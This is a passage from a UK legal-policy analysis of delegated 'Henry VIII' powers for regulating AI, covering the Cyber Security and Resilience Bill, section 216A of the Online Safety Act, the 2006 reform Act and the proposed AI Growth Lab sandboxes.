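The episode also weakens one of the main arguments for wide powers, that bills take too long. If the Lords approve the final text when the Bill returns to them on 7 December, the clause will have gone through Parliament in seven weeks, only slightly longer than an affirmative instrument normally takes. A government with a suitable bill already in progress can evidently legislate on AI almost as quickly as by order. The trade-off is that the clause mostly grants powers, and the detailed duties still have to come in regulations.

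### Where the Bill stands

The Lords made at least 108 amendments to the Bill, many of them the government's own. On 24 November MPs voted by 260 to 98 to reject Lords Amendment 108, according to Ayes and Noes' record of the vote, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). All 258 Labour MPs who voted supported rejection. Business Quarter reports that the Lords will consider the Commons' changes on 7 December.

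The government won the vote comfortably. Even so, peers could make MPs decide on a specific change separately from the rest of the Bill, which they could not do with regulations under clause 29.

### The imagined orders under the Bill

The threshold order has a close equivalent in the Bill. As introduced, the Bill covered data centres with a capacity of at least one megawatt, or ten megawatts if the centre served only the business that owned it. A minister who thought smaller centres had become important could propose a lower figure under clause 29, and it would be hard to argue that the change was unrelated to the security of essential services.

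AI developers are different because, on Smith's account, the Bill covers them based on whom they supply, not how much computation they use in training. Unlike a compute threshold, that test does not go out of date when developers learn to build a dangerous model with less computation. But a model can threaten the electricity grid even if the grid does not use it. An attacker could download a capable model that no essential service has bought, and its developer might not be a critical supplier of anything. A minister could try to close that gap with regulations, but not with a threshold order alone, because the test has no figure to change.

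The scope order would succeed for some agents. One that manages a water company's pumps, or answers a hospital's calls and books its appointments, is plainly part of the systems that essential activities rely on. Regulations under clause 29 could set duties for such agents, or a regulator might designate the developer without waiting for them. An agent that does someone's shopping is much harder to include, because the minister would have to argue that so many people use these agents that their failure would disrupt essential services. That isn't true of every agent and may not yet be true of any. A court would probably require the minister to limit the order to agents with some real connection to those services.

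The new-power order is the most doubtful. Security and resilience are broad aims, and a minister could say that stopping a dangerous training run protects the electricity grid. But the 2018 regulations rely on fines, so a prison sentence would be a large departure from the scheme that clause 29 exists to update. A court following the legal aid and protest cases would probably want clear words authorising both the prison sentence and the power to halt training.

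Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed words of this kind at the report stage. In *Alex Sobel's amendment*, regulations under section 29(1) may give the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems that they use or deploy, in an AI security or operational emergency. The clause is narrower than the new-power order because it requires an emergency, but wider because shutting down a data centre stops everything running there, including other customers' work.

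Sobel evidently did not want to depend on the general words of clause 29, and others have kept asking for the same thing. *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reported that peers called for emergency powers such as an "AI kill switch" in September. In November, after the government had tabled its AI clause, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still listed a "power to stop" among the things that were missing. If ministers later claimed that clause 29 gave them such a power, a developer's lawyers would point out how many parliamentarians had thought it did not.

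## Section 216A of the Online Safety Act: the power to amend the Act for AI

As passed in 2023, the Online Safety Act put duties mainly on two kinds of internet service: user-to-user services, such as social networks, which let people share content with each other, and search services, which search the live internet. Providers of both must assess the risk of illegal content on their services and take steps to reduce it. A chatbot that answers only from its own model and gives users no way to share the answers with each other is neither kind of service, so its provider has none of these duties.

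Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (December 2025) explained how the Act applied to chatbots, and mentioned reports that some had encouraged people to harm themselves. The gap in the Act's coverage soon mattered, because Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, was producing sexualised images of people without their consent. Ofcom investigated X, the social network that has Grok built in, but in early February 2026 it decided against investigating xAI over the standalone Grok app, according to CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow. The Act covered Grok on X but not the standalone app, although both could make the same images.

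On 2 March 2026 the government tabled an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill, which had already completed its Commons stages. The amendment gave the Secretary of State a power to amend the Online Safety Act by regulations, but did not put any duties on chatbots. It became section 216A of that Act on 29 April.

### The government's reasons

The Home Office and two other departments argued for the power in a *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026). They wrote that chatbots work differently from search engines and social networks, so ministers might need to tailor the existing duties to them. The technology was also changing, and the power would let ministers act without "waiting for another suitable bill". The departments could not put detailed duties in this bill because they had not yet consulted anyone or gathered evidence about which duties would work.

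That last reason is weak by the government's own standards. The Delegated Powers Toolkit in its *Guide to Making Legislation* tells officials not to take a power because they ran out of time to develop a policy. The departments could reply that they were waiting for evidence rather than running late. Either way, Parliament had to approve the power before anyone could say what the rules would be.

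The memorandum also argued that the power was "appropriately constrained and predictable", because ministers could use it to impose duties like those already in the Act. This is a better argument, because Parliament debated the existing duties on illegal content at length. Those duties could settle the policy before ministers apply it, roughly as directives did for section 2(2) of the European Communities Act 1972, but whether they do depends on the wording of section 216A.

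### What the section allows

Section 216A, inserted by the Crime and Policing Act 2026, lets the Secretary of State amend "any provision" of the Online Safety Act by regulations, and "amend" includes repeal. The regulations must be "for or in connection with" reducing the risk of harm to people in the UK from illegal AI-generated content or from the use of AI services to commit or facilitate a priority offence, such as fraud or a terrorism offence.

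An "AI service" is any internet service that can generate content with AI, however small a part of the service that is. The definition covers both ChatGPT and a newspaper's website with a button that summarises articles using AI. The section does not define artificial intelligence, but ministers can define "AI-generated" in the regulations and exempt particular kinds of service.

Most of the section lists what the regulations may do. They may apply the Act's illegal content duties to AI services, or impose duties "corresponding or similar" to them. They may go further than the existing law in places, for example by applying a duty to all illegal AI-generated content even though social networks have that duty only for priority offences. They may require AI companies to report child sexual abuse material and deal with fraudulent advertisements, including those made without AI. They may also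 give Ofcom its usual powers to demand information, issue codes and guidance, and fine companies.

The regulations can also cover services based abroad, which matters because most of the popular chatbots are American. If they do, the section requires them to contain tests equivalent to those the Act already uses for foreign websites. According to the memorandum, people in the UK must be able to use the service, and there must be reasonable grounds to believe it poses a material risk of significant harm to them.

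A minister can do something that isn't on this list, as long as it serves one of the two purposes. Nearly every item begins by saying that the regulations may "include" the provision in question, and as England and Fox point out, the DPRRC has repeatedly warned that a power which "includes" certain things is not confined to them. The memorandum nonetheless more or less treats the list as a set of limits.

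Ministers may also amend any definition in the Act. The only provision they may not amend is section 234, which defines "harm" as physical or psychological harm. It is presumably protected because the power exists to reduce the risk of harm, so a minister who could redefine harm could widen the power.

The same reasoning should have protected more of the Act. Read literally, "any provision of this Act" includes section 216A itself and section 225, which requires both Houses to approve the regulations. The 1972 Act prevented this problem by excluding the part that contained section 2(2) from the power. A court would probably not let a minister use regulations to abolish the vote in Parliament, but the Act itself should forbid it.

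Ministers can also widen the purposes without changing section 216A, because the purposes depend on the list of priority offences. Ministers can add to that list with the separate Henry VIII power they used in December 2025, and each new offence gives them another reason to regulate AI services.

### Section 216A and the four limits from 1972

Section 216A contains none of the four bans in Schedule 2 to the 1972 Act.

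| Schedule 2 limit | Section 216A |
|---|---|
| No taxes | No express ban; allows fees |
| No backdating | No express ban |
| No new powers to make law | Expressly allows some |
| No new crimes with more than two years in prison | No express ban and no maximum sentence |

The fees are those that companies already pay towards Ofcom's costs under Part 6 of the Act. A minister could make AI companies pay these or similar fees. A general levy on AI companies, for example to fund retraining for people who lose their jobs, would be a tax, and courts have long required clear words before they accept that Parliament let a minister impose one. Nothing in the section covers backdating, but this matters little because courts similarly presume that Parliament does not intend law to be retrospective.

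The third limit has largely gone. Subsection (12)(b) lets the regulations give the Secretary of State a further power to set "threshold conditions" for AI services, like those that sort social networks into categories. The first regulations under section 216A need a vote in both Houses, but England and Fox note that nothing guarantees the same scrutiny for powers those regulations create. For example, ministers could ask Parliament to approve regulations that cover chatbots with more than five million British users and let ministers change that number under the negative procedure. They could then lower the number to cover hundreds of smaller companies without a vote.

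It is less certain whether ministers can use the power to create new offences. Jonathan Hall KC, the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, wrote in *Round 2*, the day after the amendment appeared, that he thought its wording was wide enough to allow this in principle. He suggested changing the amendment to rule it out, but the section as enacted has no such exclusion.

A company charged with a new offence would still have a decent argument that section 216A does not authorise ministers to create one. On the same day as the AI amendment, the government tabled a power to make people convicted of child cruelty notify the police of their details. According to the memorandum, a separate clause would expressly let those regulations create offences, with a maximum of five years in prison. The drafters evidently knew how to authorise new offences, yet section 216A never mentions them. After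 the Supreme Court's legal aid ruling and the Liberty case on protest law, a court might well decide that Parliament had not authorised them here. But the words "any provision" support the opposite reading, and the drafters could have settled the question by adding a sentence.

In other respects section 216A is narrower than section 2(2). It applies only to the Online Safety Act, and both Houses must approve every set of regulations made directly under it. Neither power has an expiry date.

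The section would have fitted the memorandum's description if it had said that the regulations may do "only" the things on the list, ruled out new offences, and protected sections 216A and 225 along with section 234. The government would still have had nearly everything it said it wanted.

### The critics

Hall accepted that the pace of technological change might justify the power, but saw "serious drawbacks and insufficient safeguards". He asked what members would do if they agreed with only some of the regulations, and who would give them independent advice. Ofcom knows the subject best, but Hall thought it saw its job as carrying out the rules rather than arguing for different ones. Parliament might have to rely on briefings from the government and lobbyists.

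England and Fox went further and asked why ministers needed regulations at all. If the government only wanted to apply existing duties to chatbots, it already had a model for the clauses, and it had thought those duties important enough to put in an Act when they applied to social networks. The departments answered that chatbots might need different versions of the duties. That is fair, but it undercuts their claim that the power is predictable.

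The House of Lords debated the amendment on 18 March. According to Parallel Parliament's copy of the official record, *All 11 Parliamentary debates in the Lords on 18th Mar 2026* (2026), hardly anyone except the minister defended it. Lord Davies of Gower, for the Conservatives, called it "the Henry VIII power to end all Henry VIII powers". He also said, wrongly, that letting a minister amend an entire Act was almost unprecedented. Section 2(2) of the European Communities Act 1972 had let ministers amend nearly every Act.

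Davies and Viscount Colville both worried about what a later government might do. Davies suggested that one led by Reform UK might remove all regulation of AI, which is probably the least realistic of the fears. Regulations under section 216A must reduce the risk of harm from illegal content or crime, or at least be connected with doing so, and a court would be unlikely to accept that abolishing the rules did either. A minister could still exempt some services, perhaps by arguing that Ofcom should concentrate on the dangerous ones. Section 216A's purpose limit guards against deregulation better than the one in the imagined AI Act, which lets ministers do anything that keeps its duties "effective".

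Lord Young of Acton, who runs the Free Speech Union, feared that ministers would make companies scan what people type to a chatbot on their own devices. His fear has some basis, because the section lets ministers extend to AI services the notices that Ofcom can issue about terrorism and child sexual abuse material. Young pointed out that Ofcom can already use these notices to require scanning on private messaging apps. He also worried about offensive jokes and memes, which the notices do not cover.

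### Baroness Kidron's alternative

Baroness Kidron, who campaigns for children's safety online, objected instead that the government's amendment was "limitless in wording but uncertain in application". It did not define a chatbot, and officials had told her they planned to narrow its scope later but could not guarantee that it would cover AI search. It also dealt only with illegal content, although much of what worries parents is legal, such as a chatbot that makes a lonely child dependent on it or tells a teenager how to eat less.

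Kidron therefore proposed to put the rules in the bill itself. Her amendments would have made it a crime to supply a chatbot that produced certain content, including material promoting terrorism, illegal content and content harmful to children. Supplying one without first assessing those risks would also have been a crime. Offenders could have faced up to five years in prison, and senior managers could have been personally responsible. A parent whose child was in serious and imminent danger could have asked a court to suspend the service.

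The amendments had faults. Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister, said that people could commit the offences without intending the harm or knowing about it, and that the clause on violence might cover a chatbot that promoted a boxing match. He also said the offences would not reach companies overseas. Davies asked whether the guilty person would be the engineer, the chief executive or the investors, and whether Apple would commit a crime by listing the app in its store.

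Peers could make these objections because Kidron had put her proposal in writing, and she offered to work with both sides to improve it. They could not ask the same questions of the government's rules, such as whether they would catch a boxing match, because there were no rules yet. When ministers publish them, peers will be able to ask those questions but not change the text.

Lord Hanson argued that no stable technical line separates one kind of chatbot from another, so the government had to draw the power broadly and consult before deciding whom to regulate. He called the power "tightly constrained" by its link to illegal content and reminded peers that they could reject the regulations. He was right that the purposes are more specific than a general aim of keeping up with AI. They would not let ministers regulate AI to protect jobs, for instance, or to guard against a model escaping human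 control.

Lord Stevenson, a Labour peer who had worked on the original Act, thought its main problem was the gap between what Parliament had intended and what Ofcom did, and that giving ministers more power would not close it. Kidron also pointed to enforcement, saying that the Act had so far produced a single fine of £55,000.

### The assurances

Lord Clement-Jones, for the Liberal Democrats, preferred Kidron's amendments but said what he would need to hear before he could consider supporting the government's. The table compares his main requests with Hanson's replies and the enacted section.

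| Request | Hanson's reply | Section 216A |
|---|---|---|
| Super-affirmative procedure, or its equivalent, for major changes | Promised to consult and welcomed more scrutiny | Affirmative procedure; no duty to consult |
| Companies must share technical documents with Ofcom | Would copy the Act's existing information powers | Allows this but does not require it |
| No need to prove human intent for AI content | Ministers could deal with this in regulations | Allows this but does not require it |
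| No changes for services that are not AI services | Not the intention, and probably not possible | No express ban |

The last reply looks doubtful, because subsection (9) lets ministers change how "any provision" about illegal content applies to illegal AI-generated content, and does not say that the change must concern an AI service. If someone makes an illegal image with AI at home and posts it on a forum that has no AI features, the image is illegal AI-generated content even though the forum is not an AI service. A minister could probably use the subsection to give the forum stricter duties.

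The High Court refused in *Thoburn* to hold ministers to what the Solicitor General had told MPs about section 2(2), so Hanson's assurance would offer little protection. The government has, however, kept his promise to consult, even though it had no legal duty to do so.

### How the power passed

Kidron won her vote by 203 to 148. Later that evening the Lords approved the government's amendment by 83 to 64, according to UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026). Fewer than half as many peers took part in the second vote, although it concerned the power to rewrite the whole Act. Clement-Jones voted against the amendment, while Lord Hermer, the Attorney General, whose 2024 lecture had criticised the growing use of delegated powers, voted for it.

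The bill then returned to the Commons with both schemes, neither of which MPs had dealt with before. The Lords had made 532 amendments, according to the House of Commons Library (2026), and the Commons was due to consider them on 14 April.

The government offered an alternative to Kidron's scheme. On 16 April, the minister told peers that it kept "a coherent approach under the Online Safety Act" and strengthened Parliament's ability to scrutinise delivery (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026). The alternative was probably the origin of section 249 of the Crime and Policing Act, which requires a progress report. Kidron asked the Lords to insist on her amendments, but her defeat by 121 votes to 115 (UK Parliament) ended the dispute.

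### The powers over children's access and pornography

Ministers sought a second power at about the same time, through the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill. Peers had voted to require a ban on social media for under-16s. The government proposed instead that ministers should decide by regulations which internet services or features to restrict, how, and for children below what age. England and Fox note that these regulations could amend Acts only to make consequential changes, so the power is much less of a Henry VIII clause than section 216A, even though it leaves more of the policy undecided. On 20 April the Lords voted by 284 to 158 to stop ministers using the power to amend Acts more than two years after the bill became law, according to UK Parliament's *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill* (2026). A similar time limit would have suited section 216A. On pornography, peers tried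 instead to write the rule into an Act. On 2 March they defeated the government by 143 to 140 to add a duty to verify age, according to UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026).

The children's power also shows how much policy can remain unsettled after Parliament grants a power. The government's consultation ran until 26 May, according to the law firm CMS. Westminster Brief reports that it had received more than 55,000 responses while peers were still debating the bill. Lisa Nandy, the Culture Secretary, announced the government's next steps on 8 September (Hansard, *Online Safety*, 2026). But *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* (Graham Smith, 2026) reports that the ban was still to come in November, and that Nandy had recently suggested it might extend to online marketplaces with messaging.

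### How fast the power has been

The government wanted section 216A so that it could act quickly. The table shows how it has used the time.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2 March 2026 | Government tables the amendment |
| 29 April 2026 | Royal Assent, and the power takes effect |
| 8 December 2026 | Consultation on the regulations opens |
| 31 December 2026 | Progress report due |
| 26 January 2027 | Consultation closes |
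| Later in 2027 | Government plans to lay the regulations |

Parliament granted the power in just over eight weeks, and ministers took more than seven months after that to begin consulting on how to use it. The consultation, announced in DCMS's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), lasts seven weeks. It asks which services the regulations should cover and what their providers should have to do, which are much the same questions that peers asked in March.

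If ministers laid regulations the day after the consultation closed, and Parliament took the usual four to six weeks to approve them, the new law would arrive in late February or early March 2027. That date, about a year after the amendment, seems too optimistic because officials first have to read the responses and write the rules. Ofcom will then probably have to revise its codes and guidance. Smith quotes Ofcom telling a Lords committee that its work takes time because it has to consult, gather evidence and consider human rights.

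Some of this delay would have occurred with a bill too, because the government would still have needed to consult before introducing it. A bill would then have taken longer to pass than regulations, so the power might save several months at that stage, or more if no suitable bill is available in 2027. But nearly all the time so far has gone on working out the policy, which a Henry VIII clause does not speed up.

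The government could have consulted first and put the results in a bill in the parliamentary session that began in May 2026. Chatbots might then have come under the Act somewhat later, and members would have been able to amend the rules. Ministers would also have had less to show voters in March, when the Grok images were still in the news.

Section 249 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* requires the Secretary of State to report to Parliament on progress by 31 December 2026, unless ministers have already laid draft regulations. Ministers plan to lay them in 2027, so the report will be required. The duty is mild because there is no penalty for slow progress and the power continues whatever the report contains. It may still have helped, since the consultation opened 23 days before the deadline and a minister would much rather report a consultation under way than no progress at all.

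Responsibility for the power has also moved to another department. The science department helped write the memorandum in March, but the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport is running the consultation. The Act gives the power to "the Secretary of State", which in law means any Secretary of State. The DPRRC advises judging a power by what a future minister could do with it. That advice is usually about future governments, but here it became relevant within a year.

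### The imagined orders under section 216A

Section 216A lets ministers amend only the Online Safety Act, so they could not use it to make the threshold order, which changes a compute figure in the imagined AI Act. They could, however, use it to create a threshold for AI services in the Online Safety Act and give themselves the power to adjust that threshold later.

The number of users would be a more natural measure than training compute. A small model that removes the clothes from photographs can do a great deal of harm, while a much larger one may have safeguards against making such pictures. A minister who exempted every model below 10²⁵ operations would struggle to explain how the exemption reduced the risk from illegal content.

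The scope order, which brings in agents that operate software, accounts or payments, is very close to what the government is now considering. According to DCMS, the consultation covers "tools that act on a user's behalf", as well as generators of images, video and audio. The regulations might say:

> In section 4 (meaning of "regulated service"), at the end insert: "(8) An AI service that operates software, accounts or payments for a user is also a regulated service."

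This would almost certainly be lawful. It also leaves out the direct debits that the original scope order covered by mistake, because a bank's direct debit system does not generate content with AI.

But the regulations could protect the agent's user much less than the scope order does in the imagined AI Act, which requires developers to test for dangerous capabilities in general. Under section 216A, ministers could require the provider to reduce the risk that someone uses the agent to run a fraud, since fraud is a priority offence. If the agent misunderstood an instruction and spent its user's savings on concert tickets, there would be no crime and no illegal content. The loss might not even count as "harm", because the definition in section 234, the only one ministers cannot change, leaves out purely financial loss.

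Section 216A probably does not cover a model that someone has downloaded and runs on a computer with no connection, because an AI service has to be an internet service. A website that offers the model for download might be easier to cover. Ministers may amend "any definition in this Act", so they could try to widen "internet service" to include the program itself. That would expand section 216A along with the rest of the Act, and a court would probably be suspicious of it.

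Section 216A would not support the new-power order's general power to halt training, because most training runs have no particular connection with illegal content. A minister would have a better case for halting the training of a model on child sexual abuse material, because such training increases the risk of more such material. But the section does not mention training, and its examples concern the design, operation and use of internet services.

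The order's five-year prison sentence would be open to the argument about new crimes, so the minister might leave it out. The section offers a safer way to put pressure on companies, because it expressly lets ministers extend Ofcom's enforcement powers to AI services. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and can ask a court to restrict access to a service in the UK. A developer could keep training its model in California, but it might lose its British customers.

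## Powers to relax the law: the 2006 reform Act and the proposed AI sandboxes

The government wants section 216A mainly to bring more companies under the Online Safety Act. Other powers let ministers release people from duties that Parliament has imposed. The Legislative and Regulatory Reform Act 2006 contains the broadest such power now in force, and the government plans another with AI as one of its main uses.

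### The "Abolition of Parliament Bill"

Tony Blair's government introduced the bill for the 2006 Act in January of that year. Ministers could already remove regulatory burdens by order under a 2001 Act, but the government considered this power too technical to be much use. Clause 1 of the new bill let a minister make orders for the purpose of "reforming legislation".

Reform is hardly a purpose, since any minister who changes a law thinks the change is a reform. David Howarth, a Liberal Democrat MP and Cambridge law lecturer, called the bill the "Abolition of Parliament Bill". Six Cambridge law professors wrote to *The Times* that ministers could use it to curtail jury trial or let the Prime Minister sack judges.

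The government replied that it only wanted to cut red tape. Under the draft, orders could not impose taxes or create crimes punishable by more than two years in prison, and the minister had to believe that each order was proportionate and removed no necessary protection. These safeguards made the professors' examples somewhat far-fetched. But the most important ones depended on the minister's own opinion, and nothing stopped a minister from using the power to amend the Act that granted it. The government gave way that spring and rewrote clause 1 to limit the main power to removing burdens.

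### What the 2006 Act allows

Section 1 of the 2006 Act lets a minister amend or repeal any Act to remove or reduce a burden that legislation places on someone. A burden can be a financial cost, an administrative inconvenience, an obstacle to efficiency, productivity or profitability, or a penalty that affects a lawful activity. Every duty in the imagined AI Act would count as a burden, because safety tests cost developers money and delay their releases.

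The limits are mostly in section 3. Before making an order, the minister must consider that it meets six conditions:

1. Nothing short of legislation would achieve the aim satisfactorily.
2. The effect of the order is proportionate to the aim.
3. The order strikes a fair balance between the public interest and the interests of anyone it harms.
4. It does not remove any "necessary protection".
5. It does not stop people exercising a right or freedom that they could reasonably expect to keep.
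6. It is not "of constitutional significance".

The fourth condition, on necessary protection, matters most for AI. Suppose an AI Act requires developers to run a particular cyber test, and every strong model now gets full marks. A minister could fairly say that the test no longer protects anyone and repeal the duty to run it. It would be much harder to say this about a duty to report serious incidents. But the 2006 Act doesn't define "necessary", and a court would review whether the minister's opinion was lawful and reasonable, which is an easier standard to meet than proving that the protection was unnecessary.

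The Act also keeps the ban on taxes and the two-year cap from the first draft. It forbids orders that amend the Human Rights Act or Part 1 of the 2006 Act itself, which contains the power and its conditions. Section 216A could have included a similar rule against amending itself.

Committees have more say over these orders than over ordinary instruments. The minister must consult, then lay a draft order with a document that explains how it meets the conditions and recommends the negative, affirmative or super-affirmative procedure. A committee of either House can insist on a stricter procedure within 30 days. It can also recommend that the minister not make the order, and the minister then has to stop unless that House votes to overrule its committee. A government with a majority in the Commons could probably win that vote there, but it might not win in the Lords.

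### Why ministers have seldom used it

Ministers have made only a few dozen of these orders in almost twenty years, mostly on small matters. One made it easier for village halls to sell alcohol, and another let British assay offices hallmark precious metals abroad. A 2014 order was in effect a threshold order, since it let pubs put on amplified live music for audiences of up to 500 people, rather than 200, without special permission on their licences.

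The strict conditions probably explain why none of the few orders was large. Ministers had also promised Parliament not to use the power for highly controversial reforms, and most large reforms are controversial.

The six conditions are a weaker explanation for the shortage of small orders, because a change like the one for village halls meets them easily. The work involved is a more likely reason. A department has to consult, write the explanation and satisfy two committees for one minor change, when it could wait and add the change to a bill. The Deregulation Act 2015 made a great many such changes at once. And until the end of 2020, ministers could use section 2(2) to change much of the law that came from Europe without meeting any of these conditions.

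European law required ministers to act, but nobody requires them to remove a burden, so their far more frequent use of section 2(2) doesn't show that conditions like those in section 3 are too strict.

### The AI Growth Lab

In October 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published *AI Growth Lab*, a call for evidence on a plan to relax the law temporarily for AI. The Lab would run "sandboxes", which are supervised trials of new products with real customers. Most British sandboxes only give companies advice on how existing rules apply to them, but the Lab would let participating companies operate with some rules suspended or changed.

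Under the department's proposal, an Act would let ministers create each sandbox by secondary legislation, for example one for "agentic AI in professional services". That legislation would modify particular rules for a limited time. Each company would then need a licence. According to *UK proposes AI Growth Lab*, a briefing by the law firm RPC, the licence would set out what the company may do, how much risk is acceptable and what it must report, and the Lab could suspend or end a trial immediately. The department had not decided whether central government or the existing regulators should run the Lab.

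The department's best example is radiology. Safety regulations require a registered health professional to take legal responsibility for each X-ray or CT scan, including its interpretation. An AI system can flag a possible tumour but, however accurate the system is, it can't sign off the report. A sandbox could let a few hospitals try working without the human check and compare the results. Another example is delivery robots, because some of the law on what may use a pavement is in an Act from 1835. A power to suspend that law would be a Henry VIII clause.

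### Red lines

The department intended some laws to be off limits. The call for evidence lists consumer protections, safety provisions, fundamental rights, workers' protections and intellectual property. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, Narayan (2025) described these "red lines" as "strictly out of scope", but listed "consumer safety provisions" instead of consumer protections and safety provisions. The difference could be large for AI, since a duty to test whether a model helps people to build weapons is a safety provision but not obviously a consumer safety provision.

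Later documents were less clear about the list. The UK government's *The King's Speech 2026 background briefing notes* (2026), published in May, promised "strict safeguards, including protections for consumers, workers and human rights", but did not mention intellectual property or a ban on changing safety law. The UK government's *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026), guidance for businesses published in July, promised only to maintain "standards and protections". Both documents are summaries, so the omissions may mean little. But the July guidance also describes a power to modify or disapply "legislation" in general, while the call for evidence had mostly discussed sectoral regulations.

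In March, Earl Russell, a Liberal Democrat, asked the minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, whether safety obligations would be among the red lines. She replied that there would be "robust safeguards to protect fundamental rights and safety" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). That did not answer his question, because a safeguard can be a condition in a licence rather than a red line, which would stop ministers from changing the law at all.

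The wording is vague for good reason. A strict ban on changing safety law would rule out the department's own best example, because the rule that a professional must answer for every scan is itself a safety provision. Responsible AI UK, a research programme that responded to the call for evidence, nonetheless wanted a complete ban on modifying laws that protect human rights, equality, workers and consumer safety. It also complained that the plan gave too small a role to the people on whom companies would test their products.

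A better red line would probably protect the level of safety and let the method vary. A hospital could drop the human check if its patients were at least as safe without it. Ministers would then have to say, before the trial began, how they planned to measure patients' safety.

### Making a trial permanent

The briefing for the King's Speech said that if a trial succeeds, the Bill will allow the changes "to quickly be embedded permanently into law". The call for evidence had proposed doing this by secondary legislation. It asked, in rather leading terms, whether a successful pilot would justify "streamlined powers" rather than existing processes "which would take considerably longer". BILETA, an association of technology law academics, supported turning evidence from the sandboxes into streamlined secondary legislation.

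A permanent amendment carries very different risks from a temporary exemption because it applies to every company, including careless ones that would never have got a licence, and not just to a few that were selected, licensed and monitored. It also can't be ended by withdrawing a licence.

A trial may also be too small to reveal rare harms. Suppose an AI system reads 10,000 scans without a serious error. By a standard statistical rule, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, or 3,000 serious errors in ten million scans. That might still be better than human radiologists, and researchers can check, because human errors are common enough to count. They cannot do the same for a model that might help someone attack a power grid. Such an attack would be so rare that a two-year trial would almost certainly look like a success whether or not the relaxed rule was safe. By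 then, the companies would also be using newer models than the one they had tested.

The 2006 Act already lets ministers remove burdens permanently, but the government has not explained why it needs a new power to make changes permanent after a trial. If a trial showed that a rule was unnecessary, the results would be excellent evidence that removing it met the conditions in section 3. Ministers lack a general power to exempt selected companies temporarily. Parliament could grant that power and leave permanent changes to the 2006 Act, perhaps with a deadline for the committees so that a company doesn't have to stop work when its trial ends.

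The drafting of temporary changes needs care too. Duncan Berry, editor of the Commonwealth Association of Legislative Counsel's journal, warned in 2007 against putting an expiry date on an Act that amends the text of another. The amendments merge with the older Act as soon as they take effect, so when the amending Act expires there is nothing left in it to undo. He noted that some British drafters disagreed. The same doubt could arise over an order, and a drafter can avoid it by leaving the original text alone:

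> Until 30 June 2028, section 2 has effect in relation to a licensed developer as if for "10²⁶" there were substituted "10²⁷".

The old figure stays in the Act and applies to everyone again on 1 July 2028, unless ministers act.

### A bill without a text

The Regulating for Growth Bill is to contain the sandbox powers and a stronger duty on regulators to consider growth. Nobody outside government seems to have seen the wording. The Chancellor, John Healey, promised on 7 September that the powers would be "ready to deploy next year", according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026). Business Quarter's *Government revives business regulation reform executive* (2026) still described the Bill as "proposed" on 25 November.

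Ministers would presumably hold the power to create sandboxes, and either the Lab or a regulator would issue the licences. The government has not said what procedure Parliament would use, whether the power would extend to every Act, or whether it would expire.

The DPRRC has therefore had nothing to examine. In June the Public Accounts Committee, which checks government spending for the Commons, looked at the wider programme of regulatory reform and found that the Treasury and the business department lacked a "robust plan" for cutting the cost of regulation, according to Civil Service World's *Government 'needs clearer plan' to deliver growth through regulatory reform* (2026). Pinsent Masons' *King's Speech* quotes Malcolm Dowden, a technology specialist at the law firm, who expects a dispute in the Lords over a different part of the Bill, the power for ministers to "steer" regulators.

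Two other policies make the missing details more important. The government has a target of cutting the administrative cost of regulation by 25%, which gives ministers a reason to judge trials generously, although Business Quarter points out that they can meet the target by simplifying forms, without removing any duties. On the day Healey promised the sandbox powers, the Treasury also announced that ministers had been told public consultations "are not always required". The 2006 Act makes consultation compulsory, but if the new Act doesn't, the courts won't impose a general duty to consult.

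### Too many powers, or too few?

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, told the Lords in March that the Lab was "an excellent intervention", but he objected to the government legislating on AI "bit by bit, Bill by Bill". He wanted a single AI Bill covering every sector.

His point has become stronger since. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the government intends to seek international agreement on AI safeguards through its 2027 G20 presidency before it introduces dedicated AI legislation at home. Ministers may therefore have a power to relax the law for AI companies before Parliament has passed any general safety duties for them. There is some logic to this order, because the rules that a sandbox would suspend are mostly old ones written for human radiologists, ship's captains and planners. But the power would still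 exist when an AI Act was passed, and Parliament would have agreed to it without knowing what safety duties the Act would contain.

Chris Carr, who spent three years developing proposals for a bill on regulators, takes the opposite view. In *The Regulating For Growth Bill*, Carr (2026) wrote that the promise to make changes permanent quickly "sounds like the mother of all Henry VIII powers", adding, "I rather hope it is". He thinks Parliament makes law too slowly for modern technology. He blames the DPRRC for making the powers in the Product Regulation and Metrology Act less flexible, and says ministers will need another Act sooner as a result.

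Carr's example is the electric scooter, which people still can't legally ride on public roads or pavements, years after the Department for Transport proposed a bill. He's right that successive governments have never found time for it. But scooters also show how a temporary exemption can become semi-permanent without Parliament settling the policy. Ministers have allowed rented scooters in selected towns since 2020 and have repeatedly extended the trials. A power to make the change permanent quickly would have ended this, as would a rule that a trial can be extended only once. Under that rule, ministers would have had to introduce a bill or let the trials end.

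Some of the delay also comes from disagreement about pedestrians' safety. A Henry VIII clause would let the minister choose a side, but it wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

### Why loosening needs different limits

None of the four limits in Schedule 2 to the 1972 Act would stop a minister from exempting every developer from the imagined AI Act. The bans on taxes, backdating and serious new crimes protect people from ministers who impose too much on them, and the ban on sub-delegation stops ministers from passing the power to others. These limits are sensible for a power to tighten AI duties, but a power to relax them also needs something like the "necessary protection" condition, because relaxing the duties puts the people they protect at risk.

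Those people are also less likely to go to court. A developer that has to run expensive new tests knows about it and can afford lawyers. If ministers drop the tests, the people who might be harmed usually won't know who they are until something goes wrong. Groups like Liberty sometimes sue on the public's behalf, but they would first have to notice that a change from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ mattered.

Making the rules too lax is also often harder to reverse than making them too strict. If a minister makes them too strict, developers lose money and customers wait longer, but another order can correct the mistake. No later order can recall a dangerous model that people have already downloaded under lax rules.

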